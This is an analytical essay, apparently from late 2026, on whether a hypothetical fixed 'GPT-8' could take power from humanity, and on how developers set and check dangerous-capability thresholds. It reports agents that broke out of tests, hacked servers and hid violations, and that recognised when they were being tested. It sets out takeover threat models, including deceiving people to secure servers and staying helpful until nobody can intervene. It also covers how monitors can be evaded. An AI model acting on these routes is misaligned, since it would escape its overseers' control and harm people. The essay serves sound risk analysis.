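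These results suggest that the model is much safer in the ordinary product than in the test. But even a hundredfold reduction may be too small for a model that millions of people use. Suppose 5% of agents would attack an outside system under research conditions and 0.05% would do so in the product. A company running 100,000 agents a day would still have 50 daily attempts, and the reviewing model would have to catch nearly all of them. Developers also run their strongest models in research settings first, often without the product's safeguards.

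One of the investigators is more pessimistic in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Events since July partly support this view. The Indian Express lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation. In November, the company disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this came from training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions, but is unsure.

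Slow detection is the strongest reason for concern. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with an attack that involved 700 of them, and Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers quickly tightened containment after the summer, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not improved as fast. The July agents also left many traces, since they crashed a server, sent tens of thousands of messages and wrote down their plans. A GPT-8 that could do the same work with five copies would leave far fewer.

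Training could make detection even harder. If a developer penalises cheating whenever a monitor detects it, a model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. The measured rate of cheating would fall in both cases.

The test-bench explanation accounts well for how the agents got out and why the harm was small, but poorly for why they tried. Developers can isolate a server in a week, but it is much harder to train a model to persist on difficult tasks and still give up when the only remaining route is forbidden. A GPT-8 would probably behave the same way unless developers solve that training problem first, though the July events are weak evidence that it would seek power or survival for its own sake.

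A useful test would give GPT-8, in its ordinary product setting with every safeguard on, a task it could complete only by breaking a rule. Investigators would keep a separate, complete record that neither the model nor the usual monitors could access. If GPT-8 reported that it was stuck, the fixes would be working. If the monitors detected fewer violations but the separate record showed no drop, the model would only have become better at hiding them.

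## Could such a model take power from humanity?

A model that was good at hiding its violations could cause harm for a long time, but that is far from taking power from humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no cleverer than skilled people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would try. He thinks people should already worry about anything that could end civilisation if it tried.

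*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the kind of system that could take power from humanity. The system has advanced capabilities: it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It plans, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. It also has strategic awareness, so its model of the world includes the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith does not assume that the system can modify itself, and he thinks serious risks can arise without recursive self-improvement. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%. He calls the original estimate highly unstable.

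Applied to GPT-8, the argument needs six premises:

- GPT-8 matches skilled people in the fields that bring power.
- It can run in very many copies.
- The copies pursue a common end.
- That end gives them a reason to take power from people.
- They can keep running without willing human help.
- People, aided by other AI systems, fail to stop them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that evidence for one step of such a chain does not automatically support the others. A model that can break into almost any server has only some of the abilities it would need to take power, and its hacking skill is not evidence of what its goals are.

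### Checking the abilities against Baum's list

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared the language models of the time with seven characteristics that an AI might need for a catastrophic takeover. Six are abilities, which he based on a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the seventh is dangerous goals. He combined them in a formula:

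R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

The risk of a takeover catastrophe (R) is the probability that AI can take over (P_T) multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe follows if it can (P_K). P_T depends on the six abilities, and P_K depends on the AI's goals. If P_T were 20% and P_K were 5%, for example, the risk would be 1%. These values are invented, since Baum gives none. He also warns that his list of abilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

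His first characteristic, intelligence amplification, covers an AI that rewrites its own code, gets more computing power, or copies itself. The GPT-8 hypothesis rules out only the first of these.

| Characteristic | Baum on the models of 2024 | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Intelligence amplification, without self-modification | Models wrote training data that improved those same models in narrow fields, so little of his evidence applies to a fixed model | In tests, agents hacked machines and copied themselves onto them |
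| C2: Strategizing | Poor even at basic planning | Agents finish some week-long technical tasks, but their judgement is weak |
| C3: Social manipulation | Promising, but models invent facts | AI out-argued champion debaters by text, though most of the effect faded within months |
| C4: Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, but nobody was defending it |
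| C5: Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Models solve open problems in mathematics, while people still supply most of the main ideas in AI research |
| C6: Economic productivity | Some income, but poorly suited to running an economy | Agents cost under $6 an hour, but the best one passed only 12% of a test of long tasks in 11 fields |
| C7: Dangerous goals | Unclear | Agents attacked real targets to complete tests, with little sign that they sought power for its own sake |

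In 2024, Baum judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, mostly because models were bad at planning. Testers had asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense when their word order is reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob". One answer was "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

His view on hacking is the most clearly outdated. He thought models would need additional capabilities before they could run cyber operations by themselves, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He also suspected that deep learning, the technique behind language models, had fundamental limits, and he cited a projection that good training text would run out by 2026. Neither has stopped models from improving so far.

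Baum's doubts about strategy hold up better. He defines strategizing as planning for distant goals in the face of intelligent opposition, and almost none of the 2026 evidence tests this over more than a few days. The July attack lasted less than a week and left a huge trail of evidence. Running the whole economy also remains far beyond current agents. P_T is probably still low for the models of late 2026, but "very low" would be hard to defend for a model one or two generations ahead. Baum recommended watching these characteristics for warning signs and taking stronger measures if any appeared, and several have.

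### Research as a source of power

Research ability could give a model sources of power that nobody had prepared for, such as a cheap new weapon or an invention that earns enough to rent a data centre. The best evidence for this ability comes from mathematics. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A summary of the model's reasoning alone filled 125 pages, and Barak concludes that the model can clearly make and carry out long plans.

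Unlike a mathematician, though, a model trying to take power would face opponents and need factories. To turn a discovery into power, GPT-8 would have to get things built and tested, often by people who did not know what they were for. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that even Anthropic expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to set the pace of change for most people after AI begins to improve itself. A GPT-8 that could not improve itself would face the same bottlenecks and be less able to get around them.

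Steinhardt ran into this problem in 2023, when he wrote four catastrophe scenarios for a version of GPT2030 with human-level planning. For each scenario, he estimated a 3% to 20% chance that something like it was possible. In one, terrorists steal a biology model, recruit a few people with PhDs and spend two years engineering a deadly virus. Two biology experts told him this exact plan was probably infeasible, partly because the group could not test successive versions on people. They thought other routes to a virus that killed 1 to 10% of the world's population were more feasible. Such an attack would be a catastrophe, but it would not give the terrorists or their model power over the survivors.

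### Hundreds of millions of copies, or two million

Karnofsky's argument depends more on how many copies of a model could run than on how brilliant each one is. He imagines a model that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal more than 5% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more chips until there were billions of them.

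Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million copies is more than 150 times smaller than 300 million, mainly because he expected a much smaller training run. Three hundred million skilled workers could rival the economy of a large country, while two million would be an unarmed workforce about the size of the United States armed forces.

Karnofsky expects AIs to find ways to run more copies on the same chips. A GPT-8 that cannot improve its own code could not do this. To run more copies, it would have to get more chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

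### Would the copies work together?

Copies of GPT-8 in different companies would have different instructions, and by Salib's argument even exact copies could become rivals. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky guesses that many obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating AIs at different companies. He still thinks people would be in deep trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

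Barak doubts that the copies would unite because he thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are still related to the task. A model may cheat at its task, misunderstand it or break rules to finish it, but it does not pretend to do the work while secretly pursuing its own plan. If he is right, a copy that does a job and a copy that monitors it have no shared agenda, so a developer can catch more failures by adding monitors, which would be useless if all the copies shared a secret agenda.

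The July agents partly fit this description, because they were trying to pass their test. But they also urged one another to risk their own tasks for the good of the group, and the model that METR used to analyse their transcripts tended to adopt their point of view. So a shared habit of helping other agents may be enough for hundreds of copies to act together, without any secret long-term plan. That is still far from millions of copies acting together while doing unrelated jobs in different companies.

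### Would they have a reason to take power?

The usual answer is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources, a premise Salib accepts. Carlsmith makes a similar argument and contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. An AI that people had lost control of might work against those trying to regain control, even if it did not hate them.

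In another of Steinhardt's scenarios, a user tells a model to collect all the information it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. As its past searches fill the text it reads, the model becomes more likely to keep searching, until collecting information overrides its safety training. It breaks into other computers to search faster, then predicts that people will shut it down and attacks power grids and communications to stop them. This drift happens without any change to the weights, so it could affect a fixed GPT-8. However, the scenario requires the model to escalate from a casual request to attacking humanity.

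*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which Salib co-wrote, objects that language models do not behave like this. They learn by imitating human text, so their goals seem broadly human-like, and better reasoning has not made them pursue a single goal without limit. The article also cites J. Dmitri Gallow, who examined the claim that most goals lead to dangerous behaviour such as grabbing resources. He found some truth in the claim but thought that calling catastrophe the default outcome was a vast overstatement.

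The same article argues that this comfort may not last, because newer training on tasks that can be scored could pull models' goals away from human ones. OpenAI's account of the July break-in fits that concern, since training had rewarded an agent for getting around a restriction. Even human-like goals are only mildly reassuring, because people fight wars over scarce resources. The article proposes giving sufficiently capable AIs some legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to gain from cooperating.

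Baum points out that a model that understood the world well enough to take over might also have dangerous goals. A model with no real understanding of the world might never form the idea of escaping its limits, but it probably couldn't take over anyway. A model's goals are much harder to assess than its ability to take over, because testers can measure hacking directly but can only infer goals from behaviour.

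### Keeping the servers running

People can switch off a data centre, so hostile copies would need somewhere safe to run, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests that the AIs could use deception, threats or promises to recruit people, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or the AIs could falsify the records on a company's servers, so that the company believed the AIs were working for it. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

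Engineers told Steinhardt that a large model would run about a thousand times less efficiently on a network of hacked home computers than on specialised chips. He thought smaller data centres were a more plausible target, and estimated that a hacker could seize enough chips there to run a few thousand copies of the model.

Hundreds of millions of copies of the model could run only while people willingly supplied the chips and electricity, and a group of escaped copies might start with a few thousand. To rebel and still run at the larger scale, the AIs would have to capture the largest data centres and keep them working. Chips fail, and the factories that make new ones need large numbers of human specialists, so AIs that wrecked the economy would also lose their supply of replacements. Capable robots could eventually remove this dependence. Until then, the AIs would have to pay, deceive or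 coerce a great many people, some of whom would probably tell others what was happening.

A model would need much less support to cause destruction than to rule. In a third scenario, Steinhardt imagines a government that uses a model for a cyberattack and trains it to make smaller versions of itself for weaker computers. Some of these versions lose the instruction to stay on target and spread around the world, and people permanently lose the use of their digital devices. Humanity would lose vital infrastructure, but no AI would be governing. Steinhardt considers this one of his two most plausible scenarios. It is a borderline case for a GPT-8 that cannot improve itself, because the model produces new models, although they are weaker than the original.

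### Would people stop it?

The defenders would have AI too. Carlsmith expects future societies to be much better at detecting and containing dangerous AI behaviour, partly with the help of other AI systems. He also notes that an AI could outperform the best individuals and still lose to the best organisations with the best technology. Barak thinks defenders would have the advantage in many contests if they held most of the computing power and used it wisely. Karnofsky replies that spreading AI among many companies and governments doesn't help if their AIs are willing to coordinate against people. So the outcome depends heavily on whether the model's copies share a goal, and the evidence that they would is weak.

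Warning signs should also help, and there were many in 2026, but Carlsmith doubts they would be enough. People can recognise a problem for decades without solving it, as with climate change. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warning signs could become rarer while the danger grew. Some developers would ignore the signs for profit or advantage. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra so soon after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to that last concern.

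A fixed GPT-8 would give defenders an advantage because what they learned about its weaknesses would mostly stay true. Apart from gains from its notes and tools, it would be no more capable after two years than at release. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky argues that making a takeover very difficult while AIs are roughly at human level would let people get useful safety work out of them. Even a few months might provide millions of person-years of work. With GPT-8, this period would last until people built something better. Karnofsky puts the chance of things going well at about 50%, even if humanity remains reckless.

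### Is taking power easier than self-improvement?

Some people who fear a takeover think it matters little whether a model can improve itself, because it would be able to seize power first. As Salib also argues, a model would have to solve alignment before it could improve itself without putting its goals at risk. A model clever enough to solve alignment could perhaps already take over by hacking and persuasion, which don't carry that risk.

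This argument is about *safe* self-improvement, which may well be harder than taking power. Ordinary self-improvement looks much easier than taking over the world. A model that tries to speed up a training run can measure the result, try again if it fails, and get help from the company that owns the chips. A takeover would have to succeed against opponents, probably at the first serious attempt. OpenAI rated Astra higher for hacking than for AI research, but this suggests only that one capability useful for a takeover could arrive early.

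Two well-known stories about dangerous AI depend on models improving themselves or their successors, which GPT-8 could not do. In Barak's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable escapes and creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources, which it uses to become more intelligent. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, each model helps to build the next, until one deliberately makes its successor even less loyal to people. Barak thinks neither story can be ruled out completely, but he finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. The GPT-8 hypothesis therefore excludes the story he finds more realistic, but roughly the first half of Sable's story remains possible.

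### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics think the whole argument depends on things nobody has observed. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion, researchers have seen no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. He attributes models' invented facts to overconfident pattern completion rather than an intent to deceive. Models also flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than a pursuit of power. People designed every major advance in the technology, and he says standard techniques have made catastrophic failures much rarer each year.

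He also argues that progress is getting more expensive. Between 2020 and 2025, annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

Parts of El Louadi's case are now less convincing. Gains on MMLU had to shrink because the best models were already close to full marks. In July 2026, hundreds of agents pursued a forbidden goal together for days, which is hard to reconcile with his description of models as narrow statistical artefacts. His strongest point, that there has been no runaway self-improvement, does not affect the argument that a model could take power without it.

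Nobody has publicly shown a deployed model secretly working towards a long-term plan to gain power. Barak admits that such scheming could emerge in more capable models, but he is somewhat reassured that today's very capable ones don't seem to do it. Baum mentions a suspicion that developers encourage fear of a takeover to make their products seem more advanced. He considers this plausible but notes that companies have usually played down the dangers of what they sell.

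Sceptics can also complain that some versions of the argument are almost impossible to test. Karnofsky suggests that an AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and to act against them only when nobody could stop it. A safe model and a dangerous one would then look the same for years. This is a coherent possibility, but people could learn very little about how likely it was from years of good behaviour. They would need ways to examine a model's goals directly.

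El Louadi concludes that talk of machine takeover distracts from the power people are already accumulating. He cites a claim that four firms control 90% of computing power. GPT-8 could worsen this concentration of power even if it had no goals of its own.

### Handing over the economy

Baum also describes a gradual takeover in which companies let language models run more and more of the economy, including the computers that control factories, armies and power networks, and profits rise. Eventually people cannot remove the models without causing serious breakdowns and suffering. Human oversight lapses, the models behave more and more erratically, and people lose the resources they need to survive.

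Suppose a country lets GPT-8 run its food distribution. Ten years later, most of the people who understood the old system have retired. The government still has the legal authority to switch GPT-8 off, but doing so would leave shops empty for two months, so in practice it has little choice.

In this route, people install the model and pay for its electricity, so the model does not need secret servers or a goal of gaining power. It would have to be reliable enough for people to depend on, and current agents fail most long tasks outside software. A fixed model would also go out of date, so the country would depend on a series of models from a few suppliers.

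Competition could keep the handover going even after people notice the danger. In the other scenario Steinhardt finds most plausible, companies let AIs make their business decisions and train them to be as ruthless as the law allows. One AI decides to eliminate every competitor. It sells hundreds of millions of cheap household robots with a hidden means of control and a mechanism for making poison, until the robots outnumber the American and Chinese armies by more than ten to one. The commercial pressure is easy to believe, but it is much harder to believe that inspectors around the world would all miss the poison, even if the AI understood the chemistry better than they did.

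Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not disempower anyone. People still have power if they can overrule a system, replace it or change the rules under which it works. They lose that power permanently only when they have no realistic way to get it back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual takeover for saying too little about the social changes on which they depend. The criticism seems fair, because workers, voters and rival companies would all have reasons to resist long before a takeover was complete. The country in the example could run food distribution without GPT-8 for a week every year to check that it can still manage without the system.

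### A small group with an obedient model

People could also use GPT-8 to seize power for themselves, which would only require the model to be capable and obedient. They would have much of what an AI rebellion lacks, because the owners would give all the copies the same goal and willing staff would keep the servers running.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. Barak worries about AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government told them to go after its opponents. If a purge needs 50,000 officials to carry it out, and each has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, about 50 will speak out on average, so exposure is almost certain. If GPT-8 does most of the work and only 100 officials are needed, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will expose the purge (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

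Existing checks might not compensate for this. Barak notes that the legislators who wrote the laws restraining governments did not anticipate AI surveillance or huge numbers of automated decisions. American courts and legislators have also been slower to adapt to AI than the executive they are supposed to check.

A developer could train GPT-8 to refuse to help with a coup, but Barak thinks relying on this would be a mistake. A copy inside a classified system might see only one small task and have no way of knowing what it was for, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armed forces would also press for models that refuse less often. Barak also does not want an AI to decide for itself when to leak a government's secrets.

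He would rather give strong models to the people who oversee governments, including journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read more secret material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. This could work well in a country whose institutions are still independent, but it would do little where the leader already controls the courts and decides which models they may use.

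The danger of a power grab also complicates the case for restricting GPT-8. Limiting it to a few officials and executives would make it harder for terrorists to get, but would give those few a large advantage over everyone else. Wide release would have the opposite effects. Barak, who is affiliated with both Harvard and OpenAI, favours wide access with close monitoring and narrow restrictions for specific, measurable risks. This position suits OpenAI, which sells access to its models, but the trade-off he describes is real.

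Barak also considers whether AI could shift the balance of power towards authoritarian countries. But if AI turns out badly, he thinks the most likely explanation is a "hot mess" of several problems at once. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that does significant but limited damage. The American government restricts new models to national security and AI research, and China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead in AI and robots and is tempted to strike first. GPT-8 could contribute to every stage without seeking power or improving itself.

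## How evaluators set thresholds and tell when one is crossed

No test could show whether GPT-8 would help cause a chain of events like that. A developer can instead test separate abilities, such as hacking, and decide in advance how much of each would call for stronger safeguards. Deciding early helps because a company that has just spent a lot of money on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe.

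### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is the easiest threshold to follow because Astra has gone through the whole procedure and reached that level.

The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI bases these accounts on its own research and on advice from outside experts, an industry body and governments. For cyberattacks, the worry is roughly that a model could find flaws, write exploits and run operations by itself, so attackers would need far fewer skilled people.

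OpenAI then describes a level of ability that would make the threat real. For the Critical threshold, this is roughly the ability to attack hardened systems without human help.

Evaluators avoid testing a model on real infrastructure such as a power station, so they start with cheap automated tests on tasks that resemble parts of the threat. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. To check whether it has, the company uses slower and more expensive methods, in which experts try to push the model to its limits and outside organisations run long tests.

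OpenAI turns all this into a rating by overall judgement, not by formula, taking into account how sound the tests were. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight, according to OpenAI. The company then adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It records its reasons and any foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

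OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company concluded on 1 September that it had.

OpenAI had safeguards in place before that conclusion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools from 7 August. Small programs called classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing bill. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not run the monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what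 that model could do.

If safeguards depend on a rating and the rating is too low, they will come late or not at all, which is a weakness of the whole procedure.

In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access, so an alert within 30 minutes would have been early enough. But when an alarm went off in June, the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so the slowest step now is probably a person's decision to give that order.

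### What a cheap test can rule out

Simple tests of dangerous capabilities are better at showing that a model falls short of a threshold than at showing that it has reached one. A model that fails to exploit a well-known flaw in an unprotected program will not break into a hardened browser, but a model that succeeds may still fail to break into the browser. OpenAI therefore uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and does not treat a pass as proof that it has.

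A quick test can be better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. Suppose ten of 100 models have the ability, and all ten pass the test, along with 30 of the 90 harmless models. A model that passes then has a 25% chance of being dangerous (10 out of 40), which justifies a closer look but is far from proof. A model that fails is certainly harmless, because all the dangerous ones passed.

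This certainty depends on a perfect test. Suppose a confusing prompt or a broken tool makes two of the ten dangerous models fail. Then 62 models fail, and about 3% of them are dangerous. Small choices in test design can have this effect. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that results can change when evaluators reorder the answer options or switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

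A model can also fail every attempt in a test by chance. If it fails all 20 attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who can try a thousand times would expect about 140 successes.

No practical test can strictly rule out a capability. A failure shows only that one set-up, with one budget and a limited number of attempts, did not elicit the ability. A genuine success is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. For this reason, OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI treated its Zero Energy results the same way.

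Zero Energy had no human defenders, so even if it understates what Astra can do, it could overstate how often Astra would succeed against a well-staffed company.

### When nobody can rule it out

Developers often treat a threshold as crossed when they only suspect that it is. This makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose safeguards would cost a company $100 million in delays and lost sales, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of damage on average. The safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1% ($100 million ÷ $10 billion).

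But other people would bear most of the $10 billion, while the company would pay the $100 million itself. A company that considered only its own costs would want far more certainty before acting, which is a good reason to put the rule in writing.

The rule also makes the ratings harder to interpret. A High rating may mean that somebody demonstrated the ability, or only that nobody could rule it out. Readers of a safety report need to know which, because a rating based on doubt is weak evidence of what a model can do.

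The amount of doubt needed to justify a higher rating depends on the evaluator. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology, one level below Critical, the top rating. thezvi thinks they probably don't deserve Critical but isn't confident of that. If doubt like his were enough to meet the "cannot rule out" standard, the models would be rated Critical. OpenAI evidently requires more than that, but it has not published how likely it must be that a model has reached a level before it assigns that rating.

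### How a fixed model gets more dangerous after release

GPT-8's weights stay the same after release, but people keep finding new ways to use them.

Better prompts are the easiest improvement to make. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step can often solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered at once. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that this chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without improving how well it predicts text. A safety test that allowed only immediate answers would miss this gain.

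Better surrounding software can do even more. In the 2025 persuasion study, for example, a program that chose among draft replies raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect by about half. In a long task, one missing tool can hide most of a model's ability. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has a 95% chance of success at each of the first nine but only 20% at the last, because it can't read a certain type of file. It completes the attack 13% of the time (0.95⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13). If somebody spends an afternoon writing a file converter that makes the last step as easy as the others, the figure rises to 60%.

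Extra training is the most powerful method, but it requires access to the weights or to a training service that the developer provides. A retrained GPT-8 is strictly a new model, but people made it, so it fits the premise that GPT-8 can't improve itself. If the weights are public, the developer can't prevent this retraining. Testers of an open-weight GPT-8 would therefore have to retrain a copy for harmful work before its release. If they tested only the version trained to refuse harmful requests, they would learn little about what a determined attacker would have a month later.

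Because of these gains, a developer should set its alarm well below the level it considers dangerous. In the ten-step example, an alarm set at 50% would not have gone off at release, and that result would have been out of date after one afternoon. Developers should also repeat the tests when a much better agent program appears, even though the model is the same. Testers can run the model with the old tools and the new ones and, because its weights are fixed, attribute the whole difference to the tools.

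### Three frameworks and their promises

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe dangerous levels of ability and attach safeguards to them. They differ more in what they promise to do when a model reaches one of those levels.

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI still uses the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company considered it out of date and was rewriting it, but no replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI still rates its strongest models, including GPT-6.2, using the old High and Critical levels.

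Google DeepMind's framework, now at version 3.1, defines both "tracked" and "critical" capability levels. Google requires a documented safety case before it releases a model that reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation.

The biggest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is that, since version 3.0, it no longer contains the company's earlier pledge to pause. A threshold constrains a developer much less if the developer can cross it, find its safeguards inadequate and carry on. There is still a reasonable argument for dropping such a pledge, because a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead.

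A developer can pause without having pledged to. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after an agent in training got around a network restriction. No capability threshold forced this pause, and no outsider had a say in when it ended. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI describes a real competitive disadvantage from pausing and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

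Independent raters have given the frameworks low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting methods that others already use.

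Companies scored lowest on some of the most basic tasks. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. For loss of control, the raters wanted safeguards, but companies mostly described open research questions.

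Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept a great deal of discretion by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but commitments worded this loosely are hard to violate.

These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly, and several frameworks have changed since the scoring. Even so, the raters' main complaint still seems to apply. They wanted each capability threshold paired with a safeguard threshold, so that a model able to do a certain amount of harm must have protections of a certain measured strength. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI's sections on safeguards for generally setting no level of assurance. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of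 forbidden cyber requests in one test, but the Critical threshold gives no way to judge whether that is enough.

### Tests that every model passes

A quick test is useful because weak models fail it, which lets the developer rule out a dangerous capability. Once every new model passes, the developer has to rely on slower evidence or assume the model has the capability. This has happened fast in cybersecurity. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, and although AISI had expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they finished.

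Harder tests take time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, a new test could be one or two models out of date by the time it is ready.

Pachocki has proposed a yardstick that would not run out so soon. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the logarithm of its perplexity is

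L = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

The Vanguard USA gives OpenAI's scores for predicting text from its internal code, where lower is better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model scoring 0.99 typically gave the right token a 37% chance and the one scoring 0.76 gave it 47%, a surprisingly small change for such a large gain in ability.

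OpenAI expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki admits that the company doesn't know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are much better at understanding and monitoring their models.

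Perplexity would give people an early warning that a more capable model was coming, but would not show what that model could do. Pachocki himself lists several problems, including that companies use different data and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Another problem is that a GPT-8's perplexity on a given text would stay the same as long as its weights did, even as better prompts and tools made it more dangerous. Perplexity is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to train the next model than for deciding whether a released one is still safe.

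### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In one experimental training run, it rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to OpenAI figures from September 2025. A year later it was common enough to feature in safety reports. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. He already considered GPT-6 Astra highly aware.

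OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the natural fear that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. OpenAI thinks that what a model believes a test measures may help explain the gap. For instance, an agent in a hacking exercise might assume that its examiners want to see some hacking, and so ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

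Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still show which of two models was safer, even though it gave the wrong rate of bad behaviour for both. This is some help to a developer choosing between versions, but very little help in deciding whether a rate of one attack in ten thousand runs is realistic.

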